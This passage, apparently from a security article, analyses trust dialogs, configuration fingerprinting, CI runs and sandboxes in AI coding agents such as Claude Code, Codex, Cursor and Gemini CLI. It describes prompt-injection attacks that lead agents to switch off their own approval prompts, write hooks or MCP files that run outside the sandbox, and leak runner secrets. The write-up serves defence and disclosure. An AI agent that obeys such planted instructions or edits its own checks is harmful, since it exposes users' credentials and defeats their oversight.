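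Mindgard's report also cites a rule in VS Code's guide to MCP servers as an example of good practice. The rule required users to confirm their trust again whenever someone changed a server's configuration. Under an existing exception, a user who started the server directly from its configuration file saw no prompt.

VS Code has since dropped the rule for servers that a project defines. As of December 2026, its security guide says these servers inherit Workspace Trust and can start without a separate prompt. The *MCP configuration reference* adds that the command for resetting trust in MCP servers doesn't affect them. The security guide tells users to review the configuration, "including changes made by others", before they trust the repository, but the developer can't review in January a change that somebody will make in March.

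VS Code had already used folder trust to justify asking about fewer commands. According to VS Code's *December 2025 (version 1.108)*, an agent with automatic terminal approval turned on can run any npm script listed in the project's package file without asking, because using agents already requires Workspace Trust. These scripts are named commands, such as the one that runs the tests. The exemption also covers scripts added after the developer trusted the folder.

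Mindgard's claim that both Cursor and VS Code have shipped the fix is now only partly true for project files. Codex provides some support for the fix, since it asks users again when a hook's definition changes, despite OpenAI's worry about prompt fatigue.

Mindgard's third comparison is with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a repository's automated jobs. A maintainer may have to approve a job before it runs on an outsider's pull request. This shows that changes to automation can deserve their own approval, but the rule is for people without write access, so it wouldn't stop someone using a colleague's account.

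### npm packages that planted hooks

Installing a dependency can also add files to a trusted folder without a commit. OSV's *MAL-2026-3648* (2026) lists three malicious npm packages from a single account. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* lists five, published from two accounts within an hour. Their names resembled those of real packages, and at least one included a full copy of the real package's code.

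Every package contained the same credential-stealing program and two ways to start it. An install script ran the program once, before the rest of the installation. A session-start hook for Claude Code was meant to run it again whenever the developer opened the project.

It is unclear how often the hook worked, because each package kept the hook file in its own folder, while Claude Code looks for hooks in the project's settings. SafeDep says the hook remains after the package is removed if someone has copied the file to the project's root folder. The install script had permission to make that copy, but neither account shows that it did. Hive Security says another npm worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, did search the victim's disk for Claude Code and VS Code configurations and plant itself in other projects.

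Content trust wouldn't have protected the first victim, because the program had already run during installation. A program with the user's rights can normally edit the files where an agent keeps its trust decisions, including any fingerprints, so it could approve its own hook.

Comparing fingerprints could protect the victim's colleagues better than the victim. According to OSV, the malware also stole GitHub and npm credentials and used them to push malicious updates to the victim's repositories, as in the stolen account example. If one of those updates changed a hook or an MCP server, an agent that compared fingerprints would ask the colleagues about the change before running anything.

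### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

Plugins are bundles of hooks, skills, MCP servers and other components that users install in an agent. Red Hat (2026) warns that updates to Claude Code plugins have no pinned version or content hash, so a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is in its repository at that moment. The user agrees once, at installation, but a skill may then call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server.

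A marketplace, the catalogue that lists the plugins, can prevent silent updates by pinning a plugin to a Git commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint of one exact version. Pinning is a strict form of content trust because someone reviews that version and the agent is supposed to install only that version.

In May 2026, researchers at the security company Air Security found that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned version from Git but never checked that they had received it. Git looked up the pin as a name, and someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the lookup lead to other code. The agent would then report a normal installation at the pinned version.

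The attacker must gain control of the plugin's repository, which is difficult but not rare. Air Security says its earlier research found 925 skills in use that someone else could take over, or already had, through their repositories. The company sells its own marketplace and has an interest in making public ones look unsafe, but the flaw was real enough that two vendors fixed it.

Constantin describes the fix as one line of code. After fetching the plugin, the agent checks which version is on the disk and stops if it doesn't match the pinned version. Anthropic released this fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI released it in Codex 0.146.0. Digital Matters checked the vendors' pages on September 27 and found the change in the Codex changelog but not in the Claude Code release notes. It found no sign of a fix for Copilot. Google told the researchers it wouldn't patch Gemini CLI, which it is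 retiring for most users.

The same mistake is possible with a project's configuration. If an agent fingerprints a configuration file and then reads it again to start the program, someone could change the file in between. The agent should read the file once and use that copy for both steps.

### Fingerprints for executable configuration

Mindgard proposes a repair with four steps:

1. When the user accepts the trust dialog, the agent computes fingerprints of the project's agent configuration and of any files it refers to.
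2. The agent stores the fingerprints with the trust decision.
3. At each start, the agent computes them again. If one differs, it shows the user the old and new versions and who committed the change, then waits for an answer.
4. If the user agrees, the agent stores the new fingerprint. If not, it doesn't start the affected program.

In March, the developer would see the old and new commands side by side before the server started. Unlike the January dialog, the comparison would give them a specific change to judge. If they only wanted to fix a test, they would have good reason to wonder why the database helper now starts a different program.

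The committer's name is less useful than the changed command and may mislead the developer. If an attacker has stolen a colleague's account, the name shown would be one the developer trusts. An attacker with a different stolen account could also use that colleague's name, because Git lets people set any name on their own commits. The agent should therefore give most of the space to the changed command.

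Vendors also have to decide what counts as a change. Cursor's rule is simple and hard to get around, but it prompts everyone even when a colleague only tidies the spacing in a file. An agent could instead fingerprint the values it reads from the file, so that layout changes don't trigger a prompt. The vendor would then have to include every value that can affect what runs, because an attacker could change an omitted value without triggering a prompt.

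Developers can switch between branches, which are parallel versions of a project. If two branches have different configurations and the agent stores only the latest approval, it will prompt the user at every switch between them. The agent could store several approved fingerprints, but then an attacker could restore an old configuration that the user had approved, perhaps one that names a package version with a known flaw. Letting old approvals expire after a few months would reduce this risk.

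### Scripts and dependencies

An attacker doesn't have to change the configuration the user approved. If a server's definition runs a script in the project, the attacker can change the script instead. Codex's hook review has this gap, and so does direnv for files that an approved `.envrc` loads.

Mindgard's proposal covers scripts that the configuration refers to. This is feasible if the command contains the script's path. But the script may load other files, which may load more, and some may be chosen only while the program is running, so an agent can't reliably find them all in advance. It could fingerprint the whole folder that contains the script, which would mean prompting the user more often, or advise teams to keep such scripts short and self-contained.

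Environment settings cause a similar problem. A fingerprint of the settings file would detect the change to PATH that Datadog Security Labs used against Claude Code. But some projects have a good reason to put one of their own folders on PATH. An attacker could then add a program named "git" to that folder, and the fingerprint would still match because the settings file hasn't changed.

A fingerprint also fails to detect new versions of unpinned packages, because the line that names the package stays the same. Kapner and colleagues found unpinned packages in many MCP configurations, and even the examples in VS Code's MCP reference specify the latest version of an npm package.

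Pinning a package's version makes a fingerprint more useful, because moving to a new version then requires a visible edit. Any dependencies the package has need pinning too. JavaScript projects usually record these in a lock file, which lists exact versions with a hash for each, but that file changes often.

### How many questions the repair would add

OpenAI's objection about fatigue depends on which changes trigger a question. Suppose a developer works on five projects and pulls each one on 250 days a year. If every pull brings at least one change and any change triggers a question, the developer gets

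5 × 250 = 1,250 questions a year

That is five every working day, and almost anyone would start accepting them unread. Now suppose the agent asks only about executable configuration, which changes four times a year in each project:

5 × 4 = 20 questions a year

This is about one every two and a half weeks. Mindgard makes the same argument without numbers, saying that most people would see no questions in an ordinary week.

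The figures are invented, but they can also illustrate the downside of wider coverage. The table assumes that the scripts named in the configuration change once a month, the lock file changes once a week, and no two changes arrive together.

| What triggers a question | Changes a year per project | Questions a year for five projects | Changes that still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable configuration | 4 | 20 | Edited scripts and new versions of unpinned packages |
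| The scripts it names as well | 16 | 80 | Files those scripts load, and unpinned packages |
| The lock file as well | 68 | 340 | Files those scripts load, and packages outside the lock file |
| Any file in the project | 250 | Up to 1,250 | Code that comes from outside the project |

Adding the scripts seems worth it, since 80 questions a year is fewer than two a week and without them an attacker only has to edit a different file. Adding the lock file is more doubtful, because most of the 260 additional questions would be about routine updates that few developers could judge from a list of version numbers.

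When the developer is asked fewer questions, each one is also more likely to be about a hostile change. If one hostile change to the configuration reaches the developer during the year, it accounts for 1 in 20 questions under the narrowest rule and 1 in 1,250 under the widest.

OpenAI's point about overlapping tools is fair but limited. Under the narrowest rule, a developer who uses three agents on the same five projects would get at most 60 questions a year, and usually fewer, because agents mostly read their own configuration files. A change to Codex's hooks, for example, doesn't affect Claude Code. The overlap comes from shared files, such as the MCP configuration that both Claude Code and VS Code can read.

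Refusing should also disrupt the user's work less than it does in the original trust dialog. Under Mindgard's proposal, a refusal blocks only the changed item. Similarly, if the user declined VS Code's earlier prompt for an MCP server, the chat continued without that server's tools. In March, the developer could refuse the database helper, still fix the test, and ask the colleague about the change.

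## Automated runs with nobody to answer the trust dialog

Asking the developer again about a changed server works only if the developer is at the screen. Many teams also run coding agents on build servers, which automatically compile and test a project whenever someone proposes a change. An agent there might review pull requests or sort bug reports with nobody present to answer the trust dialog.

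### How an outsider's files reach a build server

In GitHub Actions, a workflow file lists the events that start an automated job and the steps the job runs. When one of those events occurs, GitHub starts the job on a machine called a runner. A job that reviews a pull request often copies the proposed version of the project onto the runner, so the agent starts in a folder that contains any hooks, environment settings or MCP servers the contributor added.

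A runner normally has no personal files, so an attacker mostly wants the job's credentials. The agent needs a key for its model provider and usually a repository token to post comments or push changes. Adversa AI warns that runners may also hold deploy keys, signing certificates and cloud credentials. In Google's *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews*, the job authenticates to Google Cloud with a signed identity token from GitHub, so there is no long-lived cloud key to steal. However, a hostile program in the same job might also be able to request a token.

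Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, and GitHub normally withholds the repository's secrets when a fork's pull request starts a job in the ordinary way. But an agent can't work without its API key, so teams that want it to review outsiders' changes tend to start the job another way, such as with a maintainer's comment on the pull request or with the pull_request_target event. Anthropic's *Security* warns that this event runs with the base repository's secrets. If the job then copies the outsider's version into the agent's working folder, the outsider's files and the team's secrets are on the same machine.

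### Yes, no, or a decision made beforehand

A tool that can't show its trust dialog can assume the project is trusted, assume it is untrusted, or require the operator (the person who sets up the job) to record a decision beforehand somewhere the project can't change.

In its non-interactive mode, which scripts start with the "-p" option, Claude Code proceeds as if someone had accepted the trust dialog. Anthropic says this applies to the project's MCP servers as well as its hooks. But if the model proposes a command that needs approval and nobody can give it, Claude Code denies the command. A build server may therefore run a stranger's hook and then refuse to run the model's command.

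An automated run should arguably treat the project as trusted, because the operator chose to start the agent there. This is reasonable for a nightly job on code the team has already merged. The argument is much weaker for a job on pull requests, because the operator chose the repository but not who wrote the code.

Claude Code's "--bare" option comes close to treating an unanswered trust dialog as a refusal. It skips hooks, MCP servers, plugins, skills and instruction files, including the ones in the user's home folder. Anthropic recommends it for scripts and says it will become the default for "-p" in a future release. The option limits only what the agent loads by itself, so a contributor's code can still run if the operator allows the model to run the tests.

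The operator is well placed to decide because they know which events start the job and whose files it will handle. But they usually record the decision in the workflow file, which is also in the repository. In an ordinary pull request run, GitHub uses the pull request's version of that file, so an outsider could add a trust flag along with the malicious settings. They would gain little, because they could just as easily add a step that runs their program. With pull_request_target, GitHub uses the repository's own version, so the outsider can't change the flag.

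### The Gemini CLI advisory

Gemini CLI used to treat a workspace as trusted when nobody answered the trust dialog, but Google changed it to require a decision before the run. The old behaviour was deliberate. When galz10 (2026) proposed a change in February to help the tool recognise headless runs, an automatic summary of the proposal described these runs as bypassing trust prompts "as intended".

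About ten weeks later, Google published an advisory with the maximum severity score of 10.0, reproduced in the GitHub Advisory Database as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). In headless mode, Gemini CLI had automatically trusted the working folder and loaded its configuration and environment variables. An outsider could therefore add an environment file to the project's .gemini folder and use its values to make the tool run their code on the runner.

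A sandbox would not have helped. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) traces the flaw to the part of Gemini CLI that launches the container, so the code ran on the host before the sandbox started. SecurityWeek's *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* gives the same order of events, citing Novee Security, one of the two companies that reported the problems.

The advisory's score of 10.0 covers both the environment file flaw and a second one, which let the model run commands outside the operator's list of allowed tools. Lisichkin (2026), in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, attributes the critical rating to the second flaw. INCIBE's entry covers only the environment file flaw and scores it 10.0 on the newest scale but 7.8 on the older one that Google's advisory used. Either way, the flaw was serious for a team whose server ran Gemini CLI on outsiders' pull requests,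 but it did not affect interactive sessions.

Since Gemini CLI version 0.39.1, a headless run loads a folder's configuration only if someone has explicitly trusted the folder. Google's GitHub action, run-gemini-cli, fetches the latest Gemini CLI by default, but teams that had pinned an older version in their workflow had to update it themselves. The Hacker News (2026) also lists versions of the action before 0.1.22 as affected.

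Google's accounts of the new behaviour don't quite match. Google says in its advisory that an untrusted run doesn't load the project's settings. In its general documentation, it says the run stops with an error, but only if the trust feature is on. Operators would do well to test their own version.

### TrustFall on build servers

TrustFall needed one press of Enter on a developer's machine but none on a build server. Anthropic's official GitHub action for Claude Code runs the agent without a terminal, so there is nowhere to show the trust dialog. The action also approved all of a project's MCP servers in advance, so an attacker needed only the file that defines a server.

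Adversa tested this on a repository it owned. Seconds after the workflow started, Adversa's collection server received all the runner's environment variables, including a fake secret the researchers had planted.

Anthropic had already changed how the action handles pull requests when Adversa published in May 2026. Tenable, a security company, had reported the problem on February 12. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) records that a triage bot closed the report the next day as a configuration issue. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report within a day, rating it low at first and medium later. Anthropic confirmed on March 24 that it had released a fix.

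The public advisory followed on June 10. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) lists 1.0.74 as the first fixed version, while Tenable lists 1.0.78. Adversa's report doesn't mention the fix or name the version of the action it tested, so its result is poor evidence about current pull request runs.

NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* explains that the fixed action restores Claude Code's settings folder and the project's MCP file from the base branch, the branch the pull request would be merged into. The agent therefore reviews the pull request using configuration the maintainers have already accepted, and nobody has to answer a trust dialog. The action deletes the pull request's versions first, so if a file doesn't exist on the base branch or the restore fails, the agent runs without that file.

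This solution is neat, but it relies on a list of file names. By late April the list also included the main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, and a folder of Git hooks. It covered CLAUDE.md only at the top of the project, and mahangu (2026), in *fix*, proposed extending it to subfolders. Those files can only give the model instructions, which it may not follow. A more basic gap is that the action doesn't restore scripts elsewhere in the project that an accepted hook may call.

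The protection also depends on how a team runs Claude Code. Anthropic's claude-code-base-action, a simpler building block, neither restores configuration nor checks who started the run. A team that calls Claude Code from its own script also lacks both protections unless it adds them. For these teams, Adversa's broader advice to keep headless runs away from unreviewed pull requests, and production secrets off any runner that handles such requests, still makes sense.

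Adversa also recommends pinning the action to an exact version, which protects a team if someone takes over the action. However, teams that had pinned it before March did not receive this repair automatically.

Anthropic applies a different rule on developers' machines, where trusting a folder also covers later changes to it. That was its answer to Immersive Labs about a malicious branch. The difference is defensible, because the developer has at least answered a trust dialog once, while nobody has on the runner. But a maintainer who fetches a stranger's pull request on their own machine gets less protection than the build server does.

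### What a maintainer approves on GitHub

GitHub requires a maintainer to approve some outsiders' jobs, which can stop a run before any of this happens. In public repositories, this requirement applies by default to first-time contributors, and a team can extend it to everyone outside the project.

In some ways this approval works better than the trust dialog, because it concerns one proposed change, the maintainer can read that change first, and nothing runs if nobody answers. But it doesn't cover an attacker who has already had a small correction accepted, because they no longer count as a first-time contributor. It also doesn't apply to pull_request_target, so the runs that get the repository's secrets can start without approval.

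The official Claude Code action's nearest equivalent to the trust dialog is a rule that, by default, only people with write access can start it. In Tenable's example, a maintainer starts the agent by commenting on the malicious pull request. Before the fix, this was weak consent, because a maintainer may well ask for an agent's review because they haven't read the change yet.

Operators can loosen the rule. One option, which Anthropic labels risky, lets people without write access start the agent. Another lets bots start it, and if the operator allows all bots in a public repository, an outsider's bot may be able to start the agent with its own prompt.

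### What the trust flags cover

Gemini CLI lets the operator trust the whole project for a session with a command-line option or an environment variable. Google calls the variable GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE in the advisory but GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE in its documentation. If the documentation is right, a team that copied the name from the advisory would find its project still untrusted, which is safer than trusting it by mistake.

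Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* tells operators to set the variable right away if the job handles only trusted data. If the job handles issues or pull requests from outsiders, they should cut its permissions, limit the agent to a few tools, such as those for reading and searching files, and preferably have a maintainer start each review before they set the variable.

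The flag is therefore on in both cases, so it doesn't show whether anyone did the hardening. Limiting tools restricts what the model can do, but the project's environment file and MCP servers don't depend on the model's choices. If the job has copied an outsider's version of the project, setting the variable could bring back much of the risk that the fix removed, though the reduced permissions would limit the damage.

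The operator can make a narrower grant with Claude Code's "--bare" option by naming a settings file or an MCP configuration on the command line and leaving everything else off. The named file has to come from somewhere the contributor can't edit, or the run will still load configuration the contributor controls.

| Headless run | What happens to the project's configuration | How the operator can change this |
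|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with "-p" | Loads | Add "--bare" |
| Claude Code with "-p" and "--bare" | Does not load | Name particular settings or servers |
| Official Claude Code action on a pull request | The base branch's version replaces listed files | Merge the new configuration |
| Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and later | Does not load without trust | Trust the whole project for the session |

### Which workflows break when silence means no

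Skipping the project's configuration breaks any job that depends on it, such as one that uses a configured MCP server to query a test database. Google warned that existing Gemini CLI pipelines would lose their project settings until operators granted trust. Claude Code's "--bare" option also skips the team's written instructions and doesn't accept a subscription login, so some jobs would need an API key to run.

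An agent that carries on without the team's rules and posts a normal-looking review is worse than a job that stops with an error, because the failure is harder to notice. Claude Code can also skip an MCP server with an invalid definition and still finish successfully, so Anthropic suggests having the job check the list of loaded servers and fail if one is missing.

The stricter rule mostly inconveniences teams that run agents only on their own merged code, who also gain the least from it. They can avoid the problem by granting trust once in the workflow. The rule disrupts jobs on outsiders' pull requests less, because an agent can usually review a change without running the contributor's hooks.

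The exception is a pull request that changes the agent's configuration, for example to add an MCP server. The official Claude Code action would review it using the old configuration, so a successful run wouldn't show that the new server works. If the agent then commits every changed file, it may undo the contributor's edit. A maintainer who wants to try the new server before merging the pull request has to test it separately, preferably on a disposable machine with no secrets.

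## Sandboxes, and configuration files the agent itself can rewrite

A disposable machine with no secrets limits what a hostile project can do, even if somebody trusted it by mistake. A sandbox can provide some of the same protection on a developer's own laptop. If the job applicant accepts the trust dialog and the agent runs the recruiter's tests, the operating system can still stop those tests from changing files outside the project or contacting the recruiter's server. But the sandbox restricts only programs that start inside it, and agents start many programs outside it.

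### What runs inside the sandbox

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Its network connections go through a proxy, which checks each destination against an initially empty list of allowed hosts. But according to Anthropic, the command can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user lists files to protect. A hostile test could therefore probably read the applicant's keys, and the network limit would have to stop it from sending them anywhere.

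Codex and Cursor also block network access by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that the limits also apply to programs that the model's commands start, such as package managers and test runners.

The table shows which parts of each agent run inside the sandbox. The Claude Code column applies when the user has turned the sandbox on. The rows on hooks and Git calls also draw on Plaskett's comparison and the GitSpawn findings.

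| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor's editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands the model runs | Inside, with exceptions | Inside, unless someone approves more access | Inside, except commands on the user's allowlist |
| The model's file edits | Outside, under permission rules | Inside | Outside, under approval rules |
| Local MCP servers | Outside | Outside | Outside, with separate approval |
| Hooks | Outside | Outside | Outside |
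| The agent's own Git calls | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Many MCP servers exist to reach something a sandbox would block, such as an issue tracker or a database, so there is a practical reason to leave them outside it. But this means the servers Adversa and Datadog used in their tests would have had the user's full rights even with a sandbox on. *Configuration-Based Sandbox Escape* (2026), a guide for Codex users, advises treating MCP servers as trusted code.

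### How commands leave the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on native Windows. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can request a retry outside it. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. But a permission rule that allows the command also approves the retry, so the user may see no prompt. Accepting the trust dialog activates a project's allow rules, so a stranger's project could supply the rule that lets a command run unsandboxed.

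A project's settings can also list commands to run outside the sandbox from the start. Claude Code ignores that list if an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory, and no project can switch off the file restrictions altogether. But for an individual developer with ordinary settings, the answer to the trust dialog can affect how much the sandbox restricts.

In Cursor, commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, outside the sandbox. Yet Cursor wrote in 2025 that it did not consider the allowlist a security control and that bypasses might be possible. A hostile command that is mistaken for an allowed one could therefore avoid both the approval prompt and the sandbox.

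Users have a reason to want such exceptions. In the Cursor forum thread *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, JenC complained that so many things failed in the sandbox that it wasted time. JenC had also often seen the agent write Python scripts to edit files because the sandbox had restricted it.

### When the agent writes the configuration

Until now, the attacker has written the dangerous configuration before the agent reads it. An attacker can also use prompt injection to make the agent write it:

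1. The agent reads text that contains the attacker's instruction, perhaps in a README, a bug report or a web page.
2. The model edits a configuration file inside the project.
3. The new setting gives the agent more rights or names a program to start.
4. The agent, or another tool on the machine, reads the file and applies it.

The attacker needs to control only some text that the agent reads, so the user may have been right to trust the project. The trust dialog doesn't help, because the user answered it before the new setting existed.

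CVE-2025-53773 was a flaw in GitHub Copilot in VS Code, which had an experimental setting that approved all of the agent's actions. A project's settings file could turn it on, and Copilot could edit that file without the user's approval. A planted instruction could therefore make the agent switch off its own approval prompts and then run a command. Johann Rehberger was among the researchers who reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it in August 2025.

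CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135) let a misled agent add a program that Cursor would run. Cursor asked the user before the agent edited an existing dotfile, but not before it created one. If the project had no MCP file, the agent could create one, and Cursor would start the server it defined. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.9.

### The Takedown study

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) at KAIST, a South Korean university, looked for such weaknesses in eight coding agents, four of them VS Code extensions and four built into editors. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, sent prompts designed to trigger particular tools, and watched for changes to the agent's settings. They also read the source code where they could and reverse-engineered some of the others.

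They reported 15 security issues to the vendors. By combining several weaknesses, they ran commands of their choice in five agents and stole files from anywhere on the machine in four, all with default settings and without user approval.

One of these attacks used a web page to make the agent turn on automatic approval in the project's settings and then run a command. The study doesn't name the agents, but the setting has the same name as the one in VS Code, and someone had already reported the problem to the vendor. In another agent, the researchers overwrote the MCP file with a command that ran when the agent started the server.

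A third attack put an instruction to the model in a file name. Some agents include a list of the project's files in every prompt, so an attacker who controls one dependency can do this by naming a file in it. The agent in this attack used the model's output to determine whether a command needed the user's approval, and the instruction was to answer no.

In most of the agents, a file-system link inside the project also let the file tools reach files elsewhere on the machine. Such links have also made some approval prompts show a harmless file name when the edit would change a different file.

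Vendors assigned CVEs to two of the issues and fixed them. They dismissed some other findings as intended behaviour, largely because the user had to start the attack, for instance by fetching a web page. Fetching web pages is a normal use of an agent, so this reason is no more convincing than the similar one Cursor later gave for closing the report on its worktree flaw.

The study tested 2025 versions under anonymous labels, so it can't show which current agents are vulnerable. It also gives little idea of how often a model would follow the planted instructions. But the problem persists. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reported in November on flaws in five coding tools that let malicious pages get agents to disable their own safeguards.

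### Files written inside and run outside

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings from Pillar Security's search for ways out of the agent sandboxes in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity editor. In almost every case, the agent followed the sandbox's rules but wrote a file that a program outside the sandbox later ran or treated as safe.

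| Product | What the sandboxed agent used | Outcome by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A hook in a Claude Code settings file | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A Git folder with an unusual name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project's own Python interpreter | Fixed |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | A connection to Docker | Fixed |
| Codex | A Git command that Codex considered safe by name | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
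| Antigravity | A project configuration file | Google downgraded the report |
| Antigravity | Operating system features that the sandbox left open | Google downgraded the report |

The hook flaw is CVE-2026-48124. Cursor reads some of Claude Code's configuration, including hooks in a project's local settings file. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* explains that Cursor versions before 3.0.0 could run these hooks without separate approval when the agent finished a turn. A misled agent could create the file from inside the sandbox, and Cursor would then run the file's commands outside the sandbox with the user's permissions. Someone who had never used Claude Code would have had little reason to watch for that file.

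Cursor had already fixed a similar problem with Git. In Cursor versions before 2.5, a misled agent could write to the settings and hooks in the .git folder, and Git would later run the attacker's commands outside the sandbox, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026). But Git can also keep its settings in a folder with another name, and Pillar used this to get around rules based on file paths.

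The Python attack is harder to prevent with a list of protected files. Many Python projects keep their own copy of the interpreter, the program that runs Python code, in a folder with the project's packages. Cursor's Python extension ran that copy outside the sandbox to check its version, so if the agent had already replaced it, the replacement ran outside the sandbox too. Blocking all writes to the folder would stop the attack but would also stop the agent from installing packages, which is part of its job.

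Docker can let an agent get around the sandbox without leaving a file for someone else to run. A background service with broad rights manages Docker's containers, so a sandboxed program that can contact the service can use it to do things the sandbox forbids. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control socket effectively gives a command access to the host machine. Docker commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users may run them outside it. If they exempt a command that reads its instructions from a project file, the agent can write that file and then run the command.

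Google downgraded the two Antigravity reports because an attacker would need either social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing planted instructions. The fake recruiters had succeeded at social engineering many times.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent able to write another system's future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". That is an overstatement, since the sandbox still blocks direct access to other files, and each escape needed a particular program outside the sandbox to act on what the agent had written. Pillar also sells a product that monitors these handoffs. But the findings show that vendors can't contain an agent by isolating its process alone.

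### Confirmation before sensitive edits

In September 2025, VS Code began asking the user for approval before an agent edits certain files. Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) lists the defaults as common system folders, files outside the project, and files whose names start with a dot.

This prompt would interrupt an attack like the one on Copilot before the agent could switch off its own approval prompts. The prompt helps less if the agent edits an ordinarily named script that a hook already runs. An agent could also try to change the file with a terminal command, which falls under separate approval rules.

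The drawback is that users have another question to answer. Microsoft observed that people had been turning on the setting that approves everything "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". In the same release, it added a warning and renamed the setting without carrying over the old value, so everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again. The new name also disabled any copy of the setting that an attacker had planted under the old one.

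Since then, VS Code has also made it easier to work without approval prompts. GitHub (2026) announced a preview of Autopilot, a mode in which agents approve their own actions until they finish the task.

Cursor's 2025 policy also requires approval before the agent changes the editor's configuration. But the company warned that the agent saves other edits to disk immediately. If another program reloads changed files automatically, it may run the new code before the user reviews it.

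### Write-protected configuration

Vendors can also block edits to sensitive files outright, without asking the user. In Claude Code, the operating system stops sandboxed commands from changing the agent's settings, the project's MCP file, VS Code's project folder, and Git's hooks and configuration. It also stops them from creating files whose names would turn the project into a bare Git repository. Users can't exempt one of these files without turning off all of the sandbox's file restrictions.

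OpenAI makes the .git and .codex folders read-only in Codex's default sandbox. If .git is a pointer to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too. After the hook flaw, Cursor's list of protected paths included Claude Code's JSON settings files as well as Cursor's own. Zed protects Git's metadata even if the user lets the agent write everywhere else.

This protects a tired user better than a prompt does, but any list of dangerous files is incomplete. Cursor, for example, leaves its folders for rules, commands and skills writable. Much of their content is text for the model, so an instruction planted there could influence a later session.

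Claude Code's operating system sandbox also doesn't cover the model's file-editing tools. Those tools follow permission rules with a separate list of protected paths. An attacker who can't change a file with a command may therefore try the editing tool, and those rules determine whether the edit succeeds.

Write protection also interferes with legitimate work. If two branches contain different versions of a protected file, Git can fail when the agent switches between them inside the sandbox. The user then has to let the command run outside the sandbox or run it in another terminal.

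### Sandboxed MCP servers

VS Code can now run local MCP servers in a sandbox on macOS and Linux. Claude Code users can run a single server, or the whole agent, inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which is a research preview. With suitable limits, Adversa's test server could still start but couldn't read the user's keys or other projects.

Someone has to work out which files and network addresses each server needs. A server that looks up bug reports needs network access and probably a token, and a hostile server with the same access could misuse both. The limits have to come from the user or their organisation, because an attacker wouldn't set strict ones in a hostile project.

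Running the whole agent inside the runtime sandboxes hooks as well. But the agent needs to write to its own folder in the user's home directory, where it also keeps configuration. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a session with that access could leave behind hooks or MCP servers that run without a sandbox next time. Users have to block those paths themselves. On Linux, the runtime determines at startup which project files to protect, so it doesn't protect those files in a repository that the agent clones later.

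### Containers and disposable machines

A development container holds the project, the agent and the tools they need, so hooks, MCP servers and the agent's own Git calls all run inside it. This solves much of the problem with command sandboxes, but the developer has to install Docker and maintain the container.

The container protects only what the developer keeps outside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in the container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything inside, including Codex's credentials. It therefore recommends this setup only for trusted repositories, so the user still has to decide whether to trust the project.

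The project often includes the container's definition too, and that definition can determine which of the laptop's folders are visible inside, so a job applicant should use their own container for the recruiter's exercise. VS Code trusts containers automatically, so it may run the project's code there without asking.

A virtual machine has its own operating system and provides stronger separation, but takes more work to set up. Anthropic offers cloud sessions on virtual machines that it manages. A proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the machine and gives the session more limited credentials.

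Codex's cloud service makes the user's configured secrets available only during setup, when it can also use the network to install packages. It removes the secrets before the agent starts working and, by default, turns off the network too. This prevents a misled model from reading the secrets, but it does less to protect against a malicious package, whose install script might run during setup while both the secrets and the network are available.

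Harmful code can reach a developer's laptop even when the agent works on a well-isolated machine. If a misled agent adds a hook and commits it with the finished work, the developer will fetch that hook with the next update. Their local agent may then run it in a folder they trusted long ago. Reviewing the changed files before fetching them helps, especially if the task gave the agent no reason to change configuration files.

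Isolation can also have flaws. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, reported that researchers had got Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, to escape its isolation and access files on the user's Mac. Anthropic had only partly mitigated the problem.

### Whether containment could replace the dialog

If a hostile project couldn't reach anything valuable, the user wouldn't have to decide whether to trust its author. OpenAI makes a milder version of this argument, saying that a sandbox reduces approval fatigue and lets people rely on enforced limits instead of the agent's intentions.

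The argument works well for the recruiter's exercise. The exercise needs the network while the agent installs packages, but it shouldn't need the applicant's passwords, keys or other projects. On a disposable machine, the applicant could run the tests and hooks without a trust dialog. If the recruiter were fake, the applicant would lose little beyond the exercise.

A project at work often needs much more access. Its tests may query a shared database, its packages may come from a private server, and its deployment script may need cloud credentials. Containment then interferes with the task. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, most database drivers can't connect even to an allowed host, because they don't use the proxy. Anthropic suggests running the relevant script outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full rights.

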